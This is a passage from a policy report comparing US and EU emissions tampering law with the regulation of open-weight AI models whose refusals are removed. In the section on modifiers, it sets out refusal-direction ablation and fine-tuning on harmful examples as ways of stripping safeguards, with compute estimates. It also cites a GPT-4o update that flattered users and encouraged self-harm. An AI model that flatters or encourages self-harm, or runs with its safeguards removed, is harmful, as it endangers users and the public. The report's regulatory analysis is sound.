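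The tool's developer says that most demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody can check this, because the use is private, and Lin and colleagues' applications suggest that much of the demand is for sexual content. The argument from security testing is more convincing, but it supports a narrower change than removing every refusal, since a tester who needs exploits doesn't need help with explosives. Arditi, who led the 2024 work on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker of feeling "a bit torn". 何 reports that Arditi wants researchers to look for a way to let users customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Tan and colleagues' adapters, which relax refusals on one subject at a time, are an attempt at this, but they work only while the provider keeps control of the model.

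### Hugging Face's policy and removals

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. As Stokel-Walker notes, a model without safeguards wasn't necessarily designed for any of those purposes. The company therefore has to decide when an unrestricted model counts as an attack tool.

Hugging Face's removal decisions so far are hard to reconcile. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other unrestricted models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 that, by the uploader's account, refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests. Users have to accept conditions before they can download that version. Models from other uploaders that advertised offensive uses also stayed up, including one whose makers said they had tested it by generating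 ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it removed one model and not the others.

One possible explanation is that the company acts only on users' reports, as Lin and colleagues describe, so a model can stay up because nobody has reported it. The policy's wording is also a problem, because if a host judges a model by its advertised purpose, an uploader can comply by changing only the model's name. A test of the model's behaviour would be harder to evade, but it would also catch models that people use for legitimate security work.

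### What can be done about a modified copy

A developer that finds a modified copy can report it to the host and test it to see which safeguard failed. The result may help the developer protect its next model. The developer can also check whether the uploader or anyone using the copy has broken the original licence. Lin and colleagues found that at least 25.5 per cent of the uncensored models behind the web applications were used in breach of their licences. Lineage records may then help the developer find other copies made from the same model.

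The host can remove the copy, require users to accept conditions or identify themselves, or attach a warning. It can also search its whole collection for particular problems. In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five "uncensored" models carrying malware, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Missing refusals are harder to find than malware, because a scanner can recognise a hidden program in a file, but a tester usually has to run a model to find out what it refuses. A single scan isn't enough for either purpose, because uploaders can change their files later. In two of the five models, the uploader added the instruction that triggered the malware only on 26 November, the day before malspark published its findings.

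Removing a modified model from a hosting platform makes it harder to find, which probably deters some casual users. But people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies and can upload them again. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had spread to five other platforms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that when another host banned image models that imitate real people, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removals can also make tracking harder by pushing people towards private channels where nobody publishes tags or download counts.

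Even if every host removed every modified copy, the original model would still be public and anyone could modify it again. Regulators can inspect trucks at the roadside to estimate how many have been tampered with, but they have no comparable way to sample models on private computers. A commentary in Lawfare calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their cyber defences instead. This advice is sound for software flaws, which defenders can repair before an attacker finds them, but less helpful against fraud or biological weapons, where there may be no flaw to patch.

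## What happened when tampering with engines was banned

Section 1068.50 applies to companies that make engines. A second set of US rules applies to everyone who handles an engine afterwards, including its owner. These rules ban disabling an emission control or selling the means to do so. Diesel owners had several reasons to ignore them, and hundreds of thousands did.

### What the law forbids

Section 203 of the Clean Air Act, as quoted in EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), bans tampering and defeat devices. Tampering means removing or disabling any device or design feature that a manufacturer installed to meet the emission rules. Defeat devices are parts or software made to bypass or disable such a control. The table lists what the government has to show and the most it could claim in 2020.

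| What someone does | What they must have known | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Disables a control before the vehicle reaches its first buyer | Nothing | $48,192 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer, $4,819 for anyone else |
| Disables a control after that | That they were disabling it | The same |
| Makes, sells, offers or installs a defeat device | What people would use it for, or enough that they should have known | $4,819 per device |

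The Act's wording on defeat devices is broad. A seller can't plead ignorance if the product's purpose was obvious. Defeating a control need only be "a principal effect" of the part, so a part that also adds power is still covered. EPA's own rules, 40 CFR 1068.101, prohibit only "knowingly" making, selling or installing such a part, but they are more detailed than the Act in other respects. Running an engine without the exhaust fluid it needs counts as tampering, and anyone who causes another person to break the rules is also in violation.

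Under the rules, a mechanic may disable a control to repair an engine, and an owner may modify an engine to deal with a temporary emergency, but both must restore the control afterwards. The rules also let people remove controls from some off-road engines used solely for competition, but this exception doesn't cover pickup trucks.

### How EPA counted 550,000 pickups

A modern diesel truck's computer monitors the emission controls and reports a fault if one is missing, so someone who removes the hardware almost always has to change the software too. They usually do this with a "delete tune", a file that reprograms the computer to run without the controls and without showing a warning light.

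EPA used sales of delete tunes to count altered trucks. A buyer typically has to enter a truck's identification number to unlock a tune file, so each file works on only one truck at a time. EPA's enforcement staff collected sales records during about five years of investigations and counted each tune sold as one truck with its controls removed.

For some products, EPA had the maker's own sales figures. For others it had records only from distributors, and it had to guess how much of the market those records covered. It chose 25, 50 or 75 per cent, depending on how many other shops sold the product, and calculated

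estimated sales = recorded sales / assumed share of the market.

If the records showed 3,000 sales, for example, the estimate would be 4,000 at 75 per cent and 12,000 at 25 per cent.

The records alone accounted for 352,109 trucks altered between 2009 and 2019. The extrapolation raised the total to 557,478, so more than a third of the well-known figure of 550,000 depends on those guesses. About 3.8 million diesel trucks of that size were from model year 2003 or later, so the altered share was 9 per cent based on the records alone and 15 per cent with the extrapolation. In North Dakota the estimated share was about a quarter.

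To estimate the extra pollution, EPA used

extra pollution = trucks × remaining miles × (emissions per mile altered − emissions per mile intact).

In EPA's tests, trucks with all their controls removed emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide as intact ones, and 15 to 40 times as much particulate matter. Over their remaining lives, the 557,478 trucks would emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, or about one ton each, and 5,000 tons of particulate matter. EPA compared the effect on air quality to adding more than 9 million intact diesel pickups to the roads.

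The total covers only part of the tampering in the United States, as EPA stressed. It includes only pickups weighing between 8,500 and 14,000 pounds, so it leaves out larger trucks, cars, motorcycles and farm machinery. It also leaves out sellers that EPA had not investigated and 12 lines of delete tunes for which the agency had no sales data. It counts only trucks that lost all their emissions controls, although EPA's tests showed that a tune can triple nitrogen oxide emissions with the filters and catalysts still in place.

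The estimate could also be too high if some buyers never installed a tune or later restored their trucks, or if the guesses about market share were too low. The omissions seem larger than these errors, so the true number of tampered vehicles was probably higher. DieselNet's *US EPA confirms widespread emission tampering in diesel pickups* (2020) described the report as apparently the first attempt in any country to measure the scale of tampering.

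About half the trucks were no more than three years old when their owners altered them, and over 85 per cent were no more than eight, so worn-out equipment can't be the whole explanation. EPA lists other motives, including more power, better fuel economy and avoiding the cost and time of maintenance.

### Pursuing the suppliers

To act against individual owners, EPA would have had to find and inspect hundreds of thousands of private trucks. The tunes behind its estimate came from only 28 manufacturers, an average of about 20,000 trucks each. EPA therefore concentrated on the companies that made and sold defeat devices, on garages that routinely installed them, and on tampering with commercial fleets. It left most action against owners to the states. EPA can't delegate enforcement of the federal bans to the states, but many have their own laws against tampering or driving a tampered vehicle.

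EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority from fiscal year 2020 through 2023. According to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*, the agency completed 172 civil cases with penalties of $55.5 million, an average of about $323,000 per case. It also completed 17 criminal cases, which brought $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison.

One of the largest cases concerned Rudy's Performance Parts, a company in North Carolina. According to EPA's *Rudy’s Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement*, the company sold or installed over 250,000 defeat devices for diesel pickups between 2014 and 2019. The company and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, agreed to pay a civil penalty of $7 million. Both also pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate the Clean Air Act. The company received a criminal fine of $2.4 million, and Rudolf received a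 $600,000 criminal fine and three years of probation.

At 2020 rates, the maximum civil penalty for 250,000 devices would have been

250,000 × $4,819 ≈ $1.2 billion.

The $7 million that Rudy's agreed to pay comes to about $28 per device. EPA accepted the lower sum because the company and its owner could not afford more. The statutory maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a business that sells so many units will pay, and the other terms of the settlement may matter more.

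Those terms were fairly thorough. Rudy's had to stop making and selling defeat devices, destroy its stock, end technical support, refuse warranty claims and tell known customers about the settlement. It could not sell the designs to another company, and its staff had to give up any devices on their own vehicles. But the terms EPA lists do not include finding customers' trucks and restoring their controls.

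In 2023 the government also sued eBay over defeat devices that other people had listed on its site. A federal district court dismissed the case, and *EPA Appeals Dismissal of Suit Against eBay*, by the law firm Sidley, summarises three reasons. The court held that eBay did not itself sell the products, and that its role in the transactions was too limited to show that it had caused the violations. It also held that eBay's help with listings was covered by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. The government appealed but withdrew on 24 April 2025, according to Sidley's *EPA Drops Suit Against eBay*, so the dismissal stands and the appeal court never ruled on it.

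The government did better in a second case, against EZ Lynk, which sells a system that vehicle owners use to install software, including delete tunes written by others. In August 2025 the federal appeals court in New York let the suit proceed. Sidley's *Second Circuit Clarifies Scope of Communications Decency Act Immunity* (2025) explains that the government had plausibly alleged that EZ Lynk "directly and materially contributed to" the illegal software. The court thought the company had played an active role in spreading the tunes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Emissions Software Firm’s Decency Act Gambit Fails on Appeal* (2025). The ruling came early in the case, so the government still had to prove its allegations.

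The two cases suggest that a business risks more if it helps people make or distribute a defeat device than if it runs a general marketplace where others sell one. Section 230 was only one of eBay's three defences. Even without it, the government would have had to persuade a court that a ban on selling covers a company that lets others sell. A law on modified AI models could avoid this problem by explicitly covering the sites that host them.

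### Whether enforcement reduced tampering

EPA's figures show a lot of enforcement, but they don't show that fewer people tampered. In January 2023 EPA's inspector general, its independent auditor, reported that the agency was not on track to reach the initiative's goals. Starfield (2023), in *Response to the Office of Inspector General Report*, replied for EPA's enforcement office that the audit had overlooked the office's accomplishments, but promised that the office would carry out the corrective actions it had proposed.

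Later that year, EPA concluded that it had met the goals. *EPA Loosens Grip On Emission Delete Enforcement*, an article in the enthusiasts' magazine Diesel Army, quotes the agency as saying that it had achieved "general deterrence through robust enforcement". It cites as evidence that EPA had resolved over 130 cases covering more than 539,000 violations. A violation is usually a part that someone has already made or sold, so the number is a better measure of past tampering than of how many people the cases deterred.

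EPA then left defeat devices off its list of national priorities for 2024 to 2027 and returned them to ordinary enforcement. SEMA, the trade association for makers of aftermarket car parts, welcomed this in SEMA News' *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* as recognition of the industry's commitment to complying with the emission rules. SEMA has an interest in saying so, but it could be partly right. Many well-known suppliers had settled with EPA and agreed to stop selling defeat devices, which must have made them harder to buy from an ordinary shop.

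Nobody seems to have measured the result. The 2020 report covers sales up to 2019, before the initiative began, and EPA has not published a comparable estimate for later years. Even a fall in recorded sales would be hard to interpret, because EPA had found that parts of the industry operate in secret and keep sales out of their business records. Enforcement could drive buyers to those sellers without changing how many trucks lose their emissions controls.

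A better test would be whether the share of trucks on the road with missing controls fell faster in states with stricter enforcement. Inspectors could stop a random sample of trucks in several states before and after a period of enforcement, or measure exhaust from passing trucks. Without such a test, the fairest conclusion is that EPA put some large suppliers out of the business and may have prevented a good deal of tampering, but the agency can't say how much.

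### Why truckers and farmers resisted

Much of the anger that led to the later policy change was about failures in the exhaust-fluid systems that most diesel trucks have used since 2010. Before August 2025, a fault could limit a truck to five miles per hour within hours, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Takes Additional Measures to Address Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Issues* (2026). A broken sensor could strand a driver even with a full tank. A farmer could lose several days of work to a breakdown at harvest.

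Repairs could be difficult because manufacturers often refused to share diagnostic software with independent mechanics, arguing that the law against tampering forbade it or that others would use the tools to bypass controls. Overdrive's *EPA mandate* describes how owners then had to tow their vehicles to a dealer or drive them there carefully.

The price of the fluid was probably a minor complaint. Environmental groups put it at $3.50 per gallon and estimate that one gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel, which works out at

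$3.50 / 50 = 7 cents

for each gallon of diesel. A truck that burns 15,000 gallons a year would need about $1,050 worth of fluid. One long breakdown could easily cost more than that in lost work, so making the controls more reliable might do more to discourage tampering than making the fluid cheaper.

*Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes* (Roberts and Lockridge, 2026) reports that Republican lawmakers, particularly from rural states, also argued that the government was treating small garages as criminals while larger polluters escaped prosecution. The best-known example was Troy Lake, a diesel garage owner. Between 2017 and 2020, his company disabled the diagnostic systems on at least 344 heavy trucks so that the systems would not detect that other garages and fleets had disabled the emission controls. Lake pleaded guilty in 2024, and a court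 imposed a fine and a sentence of a year and a day. President Trump pardoned him in the autumn of 2025.

Lake's case fits the description of a small business, but not of an owner making an emergency repair, because the trucks belonged to others and the work hid permanent changes.

### The end of criminal cases

On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with onboard diagnostics, the systems that monitor a vehicle's emission controls. Prosecutors also received orders to drop pending cases. The department cited fairness and better use of its resources, and said it would still bring civil cases when appropriate.

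Its legal argument depends on the wording of the Act's criminal provision. Section 203 carries only civil penalties, but a different part of the Act makes it a felony to tamper with a "monitoring device or method required to be maintained". The National Agricultural Law Center traces the argument to a defendant whom a jury convicted of eleven felonies in 2024. On appeal, the defendant argued that onboard diagnostics monitor the equipment that controls emissions, not the emissions themselves, and that the Act does not specifically require anyone to maintain the diagnostics.

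The appeal court has not ruled on this and may never do so, because after the department's announcement the defendant asked it to dismiss the case. EPA's lawyers had warned inside the government that the Act does require owners to maintain the software. The policy rests on prosecutors' discretion, so a later administration could reverse it without changing the law.

Tampering remains illegal, and civil penalties can reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle. California and the states that follow its rules still enforce them strictly. Roberts and Lockridge also quote Allen Schaeffer, who heads the Engine Technology Forum, as saying that an owner may be unable to sell a tampered truck and could have trouble with insurers. These deterrents matter more to a large fleet than to someone who plans to drive one old truck until it wears out. The threat of prison probably mattered most to garages,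 because a garage that alters hundreds of trucks can sometimes treat a fine as a business expense.

More pardons followed in July, when Trump pardoned nine people for removing emission controls and described them as just "fixing their car", according to Carscoops' *Trump Pardons 9 Diesel Tuners For Deleting Emissions Controls* (2026). Reichley's *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (2026) reported that public health advocates were alarmed, while people in the industry said that truckers and parts makers had needed clearer and more workable rules. Both complaints can be right, since clearer rules would have helped a farmer with a broken sensor, but the pardons didn't clarify the rules and gave suppliers reason to think that even a conviction might not last.

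### Separating repair from tampering

The Clean Air Act already allowed people to disable an emission control if this was a necessary and temporary step in a repair and the control worked properly afterwards. The dispute was over who could use this exception. In 2025 the farm machinery maker John Deere asked EPA to approve a way for customers and independent mechanics to override emission controls temporarily during repairs. EPA replied in guidance issued in February 2026 that the exception covers anyone making a repair.

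In the summer, the EPA extended this approach to road vehicles, two days after a presidential memorandum on the "freedom to fix". Overdrive reports that manufacturers must offer independent garages and owners the same emission-related diagnostic information, training material and tools that their dealers get, on reasonable terms. Manufacturers don't have to hand over source code or trade secrets. Owners may take a vehicle out of its certified state during a repair but must restore it before putting it back into service.

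This rule seems sensible, and it removes one of the better excuses for tampering. But the manufacturers had some reason to worry, because a tool that overrides a control for an hour can often override it for good. The law distinguishes the two uses by whether the mechanic restores the control at the end of the job, which an inspector can check only by examining the vehicle later. Wider access to repair tools therefore works best alongside inspection.

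At the same time, EPA recognised SEMA, a trade association for parts makers, as an alternative authority for certifying that aftermarket parts do not raise emissions. Garages could benefit from a clear list of lawful parts, provided that SEMA is willing to reject its own members' products. Hughes (2026), in *Trump Claims 'Right To Repair' Victory*, argued that the administration's real aim was to weaken CARB, California's regulator.

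### Engines that lose power when controls fail

NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which eight environmental groups submitted together, quote a 2001 rule in which EPA discouraged manufacturers from using exhaust fluid. EPA was concerned that owners would have a reason not to refill the tank, because the fluid costs money and an engine runs normally without it. Manufacturers chose the technology anyway. The loss of power remedied the problem EPA had identified by giving drivers an immediate reason to maintain a system that otherwise mainly benefits other people.

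The remedy was harsh, and EPA has loosened it in stages. The table shows the treatment of heavy trucks.

| Rules | What happens when the fluid runs out or the system fails |
|---|---|
| Before August 2025 | Speed could fall to 5 miles per hour within hours |
| Guidance of August 2025 | A warning light for 650 miles or 10 hours, then a mild loss of power, and a limit of 25 miles per hour after about four working weeks |
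| Proposal of July 2026, for new engines | Warning lights or sounds only |

EPA expects the July proposal as a whole to save truckers $12 billion, according to *EPA proposes ending DEF derates, easing heavy-duty truck requirements* (Cawthon, 2026). The change to the exhaust fluid rules could also apply to trucks already on the road, because EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027 and Later* (2026) mentions possible guidance that would let manufacturers modify existing engines in the same way.

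The environmental groups object that EPA never estimated how many drivers would stop using the fluid or how much they would pollute. The groups modelled several possibilities for heavy road vehicles. The ranges for nitrogen oxides reflect two assumptions about how much an engine emits without the fluid.

| Share of vehicles running without fluid | Extra nitrogen oxides (million tons) | Premature deaths |
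|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 2.4 to 4.3 | 16,200 to 37,300 |
| 10 per cent | 12.2 to 21.4 | 81,000 to 186,500 |
| 20 per cent | 23.8 to 42.0 | 156,000 to 347,000 |

The totals run from 2027 to 2050 or 2055, depending on the analysis. These are scenarios from opponents of the proposal, not forecasts, and they depend almost entirely on the share in the first column, which nobody knows. EPA's 2020 report estimated that owners had removed the controls from about 15 per cent of newer diesel pickups, which takes more effort than ignoring a warning light, so 10 per cent does not seem absurd. But many of those owners wanted more power or better fuel economy, and leaving the tank empty wouldn't necessarily give them either.

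According to the same groups, EPA's only evidence that warnings work is research on seat-belt reminders. The comparison is weak because a seat belt protects the person who hears the reminder.

Deliberate tampering could rise or fall. The groups expect it to rise once engines no longer force owners to maintain them. But some owners removed their controls because a fault could stop the truck, and they would have less reason to do so if a fault only switched on a light. The August 2025 schedule looks like a reasonable compromise, since it gives drivers weeks to arrange a repair but still makes it inconvenient to ignore the fault forever. EPA proposed to abandon it less than a year after introducing it, which left little time to find out how well it worked. In February 2026 the agency was still asking 14 manufacturers how often their systems failed.

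### The European Union's approach

European law focuses more on vehicle design and regular inspections. The EU's 2009 regulation on heavy vehicles forbids manufacturers, repairers and operators from tampering with systems that use exhaust fluid, and forbids operators from driving without the fluid. Penalties for the same offence can vary because each member state sets its own.

The Euro 7 regulation of 2024 adds a duty to prevent tampering. Manufacturers must design vehicles to minimise weaknesses that would let someone interfere with the engine, the pollution controls, the battery or the odometer, and must fit onboard monitoring that detects excessive exhaust emissions. The US Justice Department was persuaded by the argument that onboard monitoring covers only the equipment, which would be harder to argue about a system that monitors emissions. The regulation set starting dates of 29 November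 2026 for new types of car and van and May 2028 for new types of truck and bus. It will be years before anyone can tell whether these vehicles are harder to tamper with in practice.

The EU also requires heavy trucks to be inspected every year, and cars at least every two years after their fourth year. An owner who removes a control must therefore get the vehicle through repeated inspections, although a basic test can miss tampering that the vehicle's software conceals. Separate rules entitle independent garages to manufacturers' repair information, so owners have less excuse for disabling a broken control instead of having it repaired.

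A manufacturer that finds a weakness after selling a vehicle can often fix it with a software update at the vehicle's next service, but a developer can't do this for a model that users have already downloaded.

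## Choosing legal duties for developers, modifiers, hosts and users

A developer can train an open-weight model, someone else can modify it, a website can host the modified copy, and a user can run it, perhaps in another country. Casper and colleagues note that this makes it harder to decide who is accountable for harm. Lawmakers can place duties on any of these parties, but so far they have concentrated on developers.

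### Developers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), single calculations such as addition or multiplication. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion weights on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations.

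The Act calls a company that puts such a model on the EU market its provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint an EU representative. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and representative duties. None of these duties concerns refusals, so this part of the Act would allow a developer to release most open-weight models without safeguards.

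Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Their providers must test them, including by trying to defeat their safeguards, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open-source exemption does not apply. (The duty to prevent theft does little for a model whose weights the developer gives away.)

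The threshold can miss capable models. Engineers estimate training compute as

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights in use × training tokens.

DeepSeek V3, a leading open model when it appeared in late 2024, used 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, but only after someone notices the model.

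A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Its safety and security chapter calls for safeguards that are robust to attacks such as jailbreaking and further training, taking into account how the company releases the model. Of these rules, this comes closest to requiring tests after tampering, but it doesn't specify how many attacks to try or what counts as a pass. The Code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Özcan and colleagues add that the Code acknowledges how hard open models are to monitor, and directs developers towards safeguards before release and clear warnings to companies that build on their models.

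The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Unlike an engine manufacturer, which needs a certificate before it can sell, a provider only has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

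Engine manufacturers have to answer for adjustments they could have foreseen, even though they don't control what customers do to their engines. Developers can fairly object that they don't control what strangers do to a model either, but the case for holding them responsible for foreseeable changes is stronger with open weights, because only the developer can act before copies spread.

A developer can also try to stay outside the Act by excluding the EU in its terms. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market then becomes the provider. This rule covers commercial products, but not a person in Europe who downloads the weights from a foreign site for private use.

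### Developers under state law in the US

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, so a model trained with that much compute would face the EU's stricter duties but none of SB 53's.

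SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. Releasing a model for others to modify counts as deploying it, so the Act covers open weights. But it lets each developer choose its own tests, so a developer could comply without trying to remove its model's refusals.

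New York's RAISE Act is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it doesn't require tamper testing either.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to consider in their safety plans how later modifications might enable severe harm. Opponents argued that this would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for other people's changes. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky ways.

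### Federal checks and proposals

Congress has not passed a law on open-weight releases. In June 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, along with classified tests of their hacking ability. Companies may be under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that one new bill, which would require government approval before release, would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

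The main proposals have changed quickly. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft from September would also have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). None of the three bills now under discussion would override stronger state laws.

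| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

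The power to block an open-weight model is useful only before release. Casper and colleagues cite an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. MONITOR's approval and SAFE's testing would both come early enough. An emergency order to halt a model would stop the developer from distributing it, but copies already downloaded would remain.

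A check before release would still miss the risk from tampering if evaluators tested an open-weight model only as the developer supplies it. Any of the three bills could address this by requiring evaluators to test open models with their refusals removed.

SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision seems aimed at models that act on their own. A criminal who removes a model's refusals and asks for an exploit intends the result, so the provision might not cover the main risk from tampering.

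Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, and open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than nine months. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### People who modify models

Someone who changes a model substantially can become the provider of a new one under the AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines say this happens when the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, they ask whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original:

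threshold = original training compute / 3.

Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP,

and the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. To reach it, a modifier would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens.

Removing refusals takes far less compute. Running a model needs about 2 FLOP per weight per token, and training it needs about 6. Running a million tokens through the model to find the refusal direction would therefore take about 2 million FLOP per weight, and training it on 4 million tokens of harmful examples would take about 24 million.

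| Modification of Llama 3 8B | Compute (FLOP) | How far below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-direction ablation | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 15 million times |
| Training on harmful examples | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1.25 million times |
| Training on 5 trillion more tokens | 2.4 × 10²³ | At the threshold |

The true figure for ablation could be zero, since the method involves no training. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines instead use a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk. The compute used for ablation is still about two million times smaller than the lower threshold.

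The compute threshold makes sense for its original purpose. Someone who has trained a model on trillions of new tokens has information that regulators and other companies may need, and an ordinary modifier only has to document the changes. The Commission made the threshold relative to treat large and small models equally, and it expects few modifiers to reach it for now. But compute is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety, because ablation could greatly increase the risk from a capable model while using almost no compute.

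Lawyers could argue that such an edit still meets the guidelines' general test because it significantly changes the model's systemic risk. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines don't bind the courts. However, the European Commission presents the figure in its FAQ as the deciding condition and assures developers that most modifications will not trigger any duties, which would make it awkward for a regulator to fine a hobbyist.

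The guidelines also justify the threshold for models with systemic risk by saying that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, so it's fair to give the modifier new duties. Developers can easily foresee ablation, since edited copies of popular models appear within days. By the same reasoning, the original provider should consider such small edits in its own risk assessment.

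The engine rules depend on what a person disables, regardless of how much work it takes, so installing a delete tune is tampering even though the tune is a small file. A comparable rule for models could apply to anyone who knowingly publishes a version with its safeguards against serious harm removed. It could require that person to label the model, name the original and keep a record of the change.

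Such a rule could catch people who weaken safeguards by accident, since even training on harmless text can make a model comply with harmful requests more often. Limiting the rule to people who knowingly weaken safeguards would protect most of them, as a similar limit does for people who alter a vehicle after its first sale. The rule would still miss people who publish anonymously, and some honest uploaders might stop labelling their models as modified if the label brought legal duties. Lawmakers would therefore need to keep the duties light to avoid losing these labels, which are the best public evidence of how many modified models exist.

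### Suppliers of removal tools

Neither the EU nor the US has a general ban on tools that remove refusals. Lawmakers could base one on the ban on engine defeat devices, or on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which bans supplying tools designed primarily to break the digital locks on copyrighted works. That Act is unlikely to cover tools that remove refusals, because a refusal doesn't lock users out of the model when the developer has already given them the whole file.

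A general ban on software that removes refusals would be hard to write because the software does ordinary things, such as running a model, averaging its activations and changing its weights. Researchers use the same software to study bias or repair faults. A definition based on what a tool does could cover much of the software in an AI laboratory, while one based on advertised purpose would be as easy to evade as Hugging Face's policy.

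The engine rules' test, which looks at a part's principal effect and what the seller knew, would be effective against a company selling a one-click service for removing safety controls. But EPA brought most of its cases against businesses, while people who write removal tools often give them away. Once the code is public, anyone can copy it.

### Hosts of modified models

In a US civil suit, a site that only stores an uploader's modified model would probably rely on Section 230, as eBay does. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and courts don't appear to have tested whether model weights count as "information". It doesn't block federal criminal charges, so a site that knowingly distributes illegal material can still be prosecuted.

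A company that runs modified models for paying customers has a harder time arguing that all of the content came from someone else, because its own computers produce the replies. The engine cases against eBay and EZ Lynk suggest a similar difference between providing a marketplace and helping to deliver the product.

EU law protects a host from liability for illegal content until the host knows about it, after which the host must act quickly to keep that protection. The Digital Services Act also requires hosts to give people a way to report such content. These rules cover only illegal content, and a text model that never refuses is usually legal. Hosts therefore rely on their own policies for such models, and Hugging Face's removals show that the results can be inconsistent.

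Lawmakers could require hosts to act on reports about a defined group of models, such as copies of highly capable models that uploaders have stripped of safeguards against biological weapons. They could also require companies that run such models to check who their customers are. Hosts would probably remove too many models, because deleting a model costs them less than defending it. To counter this, the law could give uploaders a right to appeal and let hosts offer restricted access for research instead of deleting models.

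### Bans on tools for specific abuse

Lawmakers have been more willing to ban tools when the abuse is easy to define. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child sexual abuse material. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed to make it a crime to possess, create or distribute an AI tool designed to produce such material, punishable by up to five years in prison.

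The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added two bans to the AI Act, one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bans cover general-purpose image generators without reasonable safeguards as well as apps built to make such content. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

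A general-purpose system breaks the law if both of these are true:

- its design or capabilities make the banned output a foreseeable and reproducible result, "without requiring significant technical modification";
- it lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent that output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse.

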